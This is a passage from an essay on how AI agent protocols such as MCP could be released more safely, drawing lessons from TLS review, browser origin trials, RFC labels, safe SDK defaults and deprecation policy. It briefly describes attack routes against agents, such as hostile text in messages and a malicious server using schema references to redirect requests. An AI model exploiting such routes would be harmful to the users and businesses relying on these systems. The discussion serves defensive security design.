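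The shortage of experts is harder to solve. The TLS working group now has a standing team for formal analysis that assigns one member to each draft, according to IETF's *TLS FATT*. In *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, Sardar (2026) complains that few people have the skills, that the tools are hard to learn, and that one proposal seemed ready for its final round of comments before anyone from the team had been assigned to it. Sardar does this kind of analysis and wants better access to the team, so this is one participant's view. Sardar also reports a success, in which analysis found vulnerabilities in a proposed extension and the IETF set up a separate group to deal with the problem.

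Formal analysis best suits an agent protocol's login and authorization rules. Fett and colleagues found the mix-up attack while trying to prove OAuth 2.0 secure. But a proof about messages can't establish how a language model will react to hostile text inside them.

### Limited trials

Browser makers used to release experimental features to everyone, with a prefix such as "-webkit-" at the start of their names to warn that they might change. Web developers used the features on real sites anyway, and other browsers then had to support them. According to Conffab's *The Origin Trials*, by version 49 Firefox accepted the WebKit prefix even for features that Mozilla had built itself. According to a Google project description reposted by Ecosyste.ms, the features became "burned-in" because they were so widely available, and browser makers couldn't easily replace them with better versions.

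Chrome's origin trials limit that availability. A developer registers a website's address and receives a token to include in its pages. When someone visits a page, Chrome checks the token and switches the feature on for that page. Tokens expire, and if a feature's use exceeds 0.5 percent of all Chrome page loads, Chrome switches it off everywhere. Google Chrome's *Origin Trials Guide for Web Developers* says the cap is meant to stop a feature from becoming a de facto standard before the experiments and standards work are finished. Chrome may remove features whose use falls below the same 0.5 percent, so the cap should keep a trial feature's use low enough for Chrome to withdraw it.

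Trials therefore act on the second and third links by limiting adoption and giving adopters advance notice of when the feature will stop. They don't provide a security review. Google says experimental features must already meet its usual security and privacy standards, and it doesn't check most websites before issuing a token. It also allows a higher cap in rare cases.

The argument for trials is stronger than the data. To measure their effect, someone would have to count how often features were changed or dropped after a trial, and compare this with the prefixed features. People who run trials seem convinced that they work. In a conversation with two Google engineers that Igalia published, one speaker said that review is useful but "not as useful as actual experimentation". But the speaker was talking about designing features that developers like, and developers can like a feature that is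 insecure. Chromium's *Running an Origin Trial* likewise describes the purpose as getting developers' feedback before a standard is final.

Google can enforce the cap because it controls Chrome. An AI company could do the same within its own assistant, but if it publishes an SDK under an open licence, anyone can delete the expiry date. A trial also discourages serious users. A startup is unlikely to build its product on something that will stop working in six months if a rival protocol has no such limit.

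### Maturity labels

The IETF publishes standards, experiments and informational notes in one series, the RFCs, and prints each document's status on the first page. In *Not All RFCs are Standards*, Huitema, Postel and Crocker (1995) complained of a "regrettably well spread misconception" that publication as an RFC was a form of recognition. Companies might present a non-standard RFC as a standard they followed, and customers might believe them. Huitema, Postel and Crocker still opposed a separate series for other documents, because smaller series tended to vanish from the network and because they thought it was better to publish a privately designed protocol than to keep it hidden. They proposed publicising each document's status more widely.

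Twenty-three years later, Richard Barnes, an IETF participant, surveyed people in communities close to the IETF. Of the 115 respondents, 52 percent thought an RFC was a document in which the IETF defines a technical standard. Barnes suggested reserving the name for fewer kinds of document, possibly only standards. In the same exchange, archived by the IETF (2018), Joel Halpern objected that changing the system had drawbacks and that the survey was too informal to support conclusions.

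Halpern was right about the survey, but he also gave an example that counts against labels. People outside the IETF treated Internet Drafts adopted by a working group as finished RFCs, although the two already had clearly different labels. Halpern saw no way to fix that.

A label is supposed to stop people from trusting a document because of who published it. Labels on code have worked no better than labels on documents. Developers copied Anthropic's example SQLite server thousands of times despite the warning that it was not for production use, though many of the copies may be unused.

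Publishers should use warning labels even if they have little effect, because they take almost no effort to add. More specific labels might work better. The word "experimental" gives a developer on a deadline no reason to stop, but the developer could raise a
warning like "Nobody outside the company has reviewed the login rules, so don't connect customer records" with a manager.

### Safe defaults in SDKs and example code

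A secure default protects people who never read the label. SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer, encrypts every session without any special setup. Users have to accept a server's key on trust the first time they connect, and experts criticised this because an attacker present at that moment could pose as the server. But Thaler and Aboba point out that the alternatives required organisations to set up a key server or distribute keys in advance, and they judge SSH the clear winner. Although SSH's first version had serious flaws, which the second addressed, it still gave users far more protection than a better system that nobody installed.

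An agent SDK could follow the same approach. A new server could accept requests only from programs on the same machine until its owner sets up a login. The example code could include the login, because people will copy it. An application could ask for the user's approval before it runs a new tool, and again if the tool's description changes.

The July 2026 version of MCP includes a safe default of this kind. A tool's description of its inputs can now refer to definitions stored elsewhere, and a malicious server could use such a reference to make a program contact an address the attacker chose. Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore forbids programs from fetching outside definitions automatically.

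Safe defaults act on the fourth link because they reduce harm even if developers adopt a protocol hastily and nobody reviews it. The evidence for them in agent software is indirect. Many MCP servers let anyone connect without logging in, and Padilla blames the easy default, but the owners might have turned a login off if it had been on by default. A publisher could test whether the default matters by randomly giving new developers a starter project with or without a login, then counting the open servers in each group a month later. The experiment would cost little, and the result would apply to many other products.

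The drawback is extra setup work. Thaler and Aboba observe that protocols with little or no configuration are easier to deploy, so a login that takes an hour to set up will lose some developers. A publisher can set strict defaults much more easily at launch than later. In the dispute over MCP's local servers, for example, some of the safer options would have broken existing applications.

### Release candidates and deprecation rules

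MCP's maintainers froze the text of the July 2026 version on 21 May and published the final version on 28 July. Developers had about ten weeks to test it, and the project released trial versions of four SDKs during that time. Akamai used the period to look for security problems.

Ten weeks is short compared with the four years of work on TLS 1.3, and the period was mainly for testing the changes on real workloads. A release candidate also comes too late for reviewers to examine a protocol before it is first adopted. It only lets them examine a change before that change is adopted, which is still worthwhile when the change is as large as this one. For example, servers no longer remember earlier requests, so they give the model an identifier, such as a shopping basket's number, to send back later. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) warned before the final release that an identifier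 with unlimited power would only move the risk elsewhere.

Under another new rule, a change to the standard can't become final until the project's test suite includes a test for it. This could help with a common mistake in OAuth, where developers left out checks whose absence users wouldn't notice. For example, a test can send a program a login reply with the wrong issuer and fail the program if it accepts the reply. But the tests can't show that the standard itself is secure. In the mix-up attack, the website and the honest provider would both have passed any test of the original standard.

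Before 2026, MCP had no formal policy for removing features, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The maintainers must now give at least twelve months' notice before removing one. They have already marked three features for removal, including one that lets servers request text from the user's model, so these will remain until at least July 2027. The maintainers can approve a faster removal for security problems, but must still give at least ninety days' notice, according to *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It* (Nwodo, 2026).

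Notice periods help with the third link because they let adopters plan for the repair, which may make them less likely to resist it. But the flawed feature stays in the specification during the notice period. Twelve days after Adam Barth reported the proxy attack, Mozilla announced that it would switch off WebSocket. The maker of an AI application could likewise disable a dangerous MCP feature without waiting for the specification to change, if its customers could do without it.

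The maintainers can also now release unfinished features as extensions, which programs use only if both sides support them. In November 2025 they added Tasks, a way to run long jobs, to the main specification as an experiment. Real use revealed so many problems that they redesigned it and made it an extension, and everyone who built on the first version now has to rewrite that code. They also dropped the command for listing tasks, because without sessions a server couldn't safely limit the list to the right tasks. Extensions resemble origin trials but have no cap or expiry date, so a popular one could still become hard to change.

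### Transfer to a neutral body

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic announced that it was giving MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, from Asimov's Addendum, lists eight top-level founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and puts the membership fee at $350,000 each.

The transfer changes who makes decisions about the protocol, which should reassure companies that worry about depending on a competitor. But it doesn't involve any search for flaws, so it doesn't change how secure the specification is.

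A foundation could still lead to more review. A single adopter often has no reason to pay for a review that benefits everyone, but eight members paying $350,000 each have created a common fund of $2.8 million. They could spend part of it on a thorough analysis of the protocol and its main SDKs. The new test and removal rules came within eight months of the transfer. The foundation may have encouraged them, but a protocol with so many users would have needed them under any owner.

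The transfer could also strengthen the first link, because several famous companies now back MCP instead of one, and a developer may assume at least one of them has checked it. People have made a similar mistake about RFCs for decades.

Asimov's Addendum doubts that ownership matters as much as control of popular products. Android's code is open, but phone makers that wanted Google's maps or app store had to install its other apps too, and the European Union fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 for such practices. A few days before Anthropic gave MCP away, it made MCP tools work more efficiently by adding features to its own SDK but not to the protocol. Asimov's Addendum notes that companies have mostly shared such improvements so far, and it doesn't accuse Anthropic of trying to capture the standard. But any review by the foundation could miss features that exist only in one company's product.

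### The case for releasing early

Most new protocols fail, and Thaler and Aboba think it can take five to ten years to be sure that one has failed. Reviewing all of them would waste a lot of work. If a thorough review costs $100,000 and one protocol in 50 catches on, publishers would spend $5 million on reviews for each one that does.

Early users also discover what a protocol needs. MCP's designers couldn't have predicted everything that large companies would want. From about six months of people using Tasks, the maintainers learned things they had missed when designing it.

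A strict reviewer might have held up HTTP. It had no encryption at first, and one of its login methods sent passwords as readable text. Thaler and Aboba think some of its other early problems would typically keep the IETF's leadership from approving it today. But HTTP let people do things that no other protocol did, and the IETF improved it after it succeeded.

A cautious publisher may also lose to a less cautious one. RADIUS, a protocol for checking logins to a network, had weaker security than its rival TACACS+, but its code and specification were open earlier, and Thaler and Aboba consider this the deciding factor. WAP, an early protocol for using the internet on phones, came with patent royalties and a $27,000 entrance fee for anyone who wanted to help maintain it. Its owners didn't impose these restrictions for security, but a developer who can't get into a security trial may react the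 same way and go elsewhere.

Finally, waiting isn't safe if people are already doing something worse. Before OAuth, applications asked users for their passwords. Without MCP, companies would write their own connectors between AI applications and their data, and many of these would have flaws too. An attacker would have to find each flaw separately, which is some protection, but nobody could fix them all at once. Researchers can't easily scan private connectors, so it's unclear whether they were safer than MCP servers.

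These are good arguments for getting a protocol into use early, but weaker ones for giving everyone the whole protocol on the first day. Thaler and Aboba also note that attackers often become interested in a protocol only once it is widespread, so a publisher usually has some time between the first real use and the first serious attacks. They warn that security flaws tend to be deadly when a protocol is also hard to extend, so the publisher should use that time to fix flaws while changes are still easy.

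### A worked example

Suppose a well-known AI company designs a protocol for booking appointments. It lets an assistant ask a business's server for available times, book one, and cancel it later. The company also wants assistants to pay deposits and make medical appointments.

| Stage | Who can use it | What the company holds back | What triggers the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, about 3 months | Anyone can read it, and two outside teams are paid to attack it | SDK, example server | The company has fixed all serious findings, and another team has built a working server from the text alone |
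| Trial, about 4 months | 50 hairdressers and garages, with tokens that expire | Deposits, medical appointments | 20,000 bookings, with no serious flaw left open |
| Release candidate, 10 weeks | Any developer, for testing | Deposits, medical appointments | The SDKs pass a test for every security rule |
| General release | Everyone | Deposits, medical appointments | Specialists have reviewed each addition separately |

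In the first stage, a reviewer might notice that anyone who guesses a booking number can cancel that booking. The company changes the draft so that a cancellation must include a secret from the original booking. The change takes an afternoon because no business has installed anything yet.

Leaving the company's name off the draft would probably be a mistake, even though it would keep people from trusting the draft because of the company's reputation. The company needs critics at this stage, and at the IETF, well-known names brought more discussion as well as more success.

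In the trial, the company's assistant connects only to servers with a valid token, which limits the trial to 50 businesses. If a fault affects one booking in 6,000 at random, the chance that it appears at least once in 20,000 bookings is 1 − (5,999/6,000)^20,000, or about 96 percent. For a fault that affects one in 100,000, the chance is only 18 percent. This calculation works for accidents such as double bookings but not for attacks, because few criminals will bother with 50 hairdressers. The company should therefore pay researchers for any flaws they report.

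By the general release, the SDK's defaults include a login and a request for the user's approval before each booking. The company announces it will commission a new review when 5,000 businesses have joined or the first hospital asks to join. The earlier reviewers considered haircut bookings, and their conclusions may not hold for a cancer clinic.

The process takes more than nine months. On that timetable, MCP would have reached the general public around early September 2025, months after OpenAI and Google had actually announced support for it. Another company could easily have released a rival in the meantime, perhaps with no review. If a rival appears during the booking trial, managers will want to skip a stage. Publishing the triggers in advance would at least make skipping one embarrassing. A smaller publisher that can't afford the outside teams could start with the trial and the safe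 defaults, which cost less.

### Whether the duty falls on the publisher or the adopter

The publisher can fix a design flaw once for everybody, so it makes sense for the publisher to pay for a review of the design and the SDK. But only the adopter knows whether a server will hold bus timetables or medical records. The AI company in the example can refuse to connect its own assistant to a hospital, but it can't stop the hospital from using the open code with a different assistant.

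In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents. Private companies generally don't have to follow NIST's guidance unless a customer or regulator requires it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and places most of the duty on manufacturers, the companies that put software or hardware products on the market. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also supply products with secure default settings, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, and take due care when they include other people's components, even free ones.

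If the accounting firm sells a program in the EU that includes an MCP SDK, it will therefore have to check the SDK. An AI company has the same duties for the applications it sells. The Act places much lighter duties on organisations that support open-source software without selling it, which probably describes a foundation. A specification is a document, so the Act covers its flaws only when they appear in products that follow it.

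In terms of the earlier models, the Act raises the adopter's own loss from a flaw, so more adopters should find a review worthwhile. It could also lead a thousand firms to inspect the same SDK separately. The Act allows for voluntary schemes to assess open-source software, which could let many firms rely on one assessment. The assessors would have to examine the protocol's design as well as the code. Otherwise, they could approve an SDK that correctly follows an unsafe rule.
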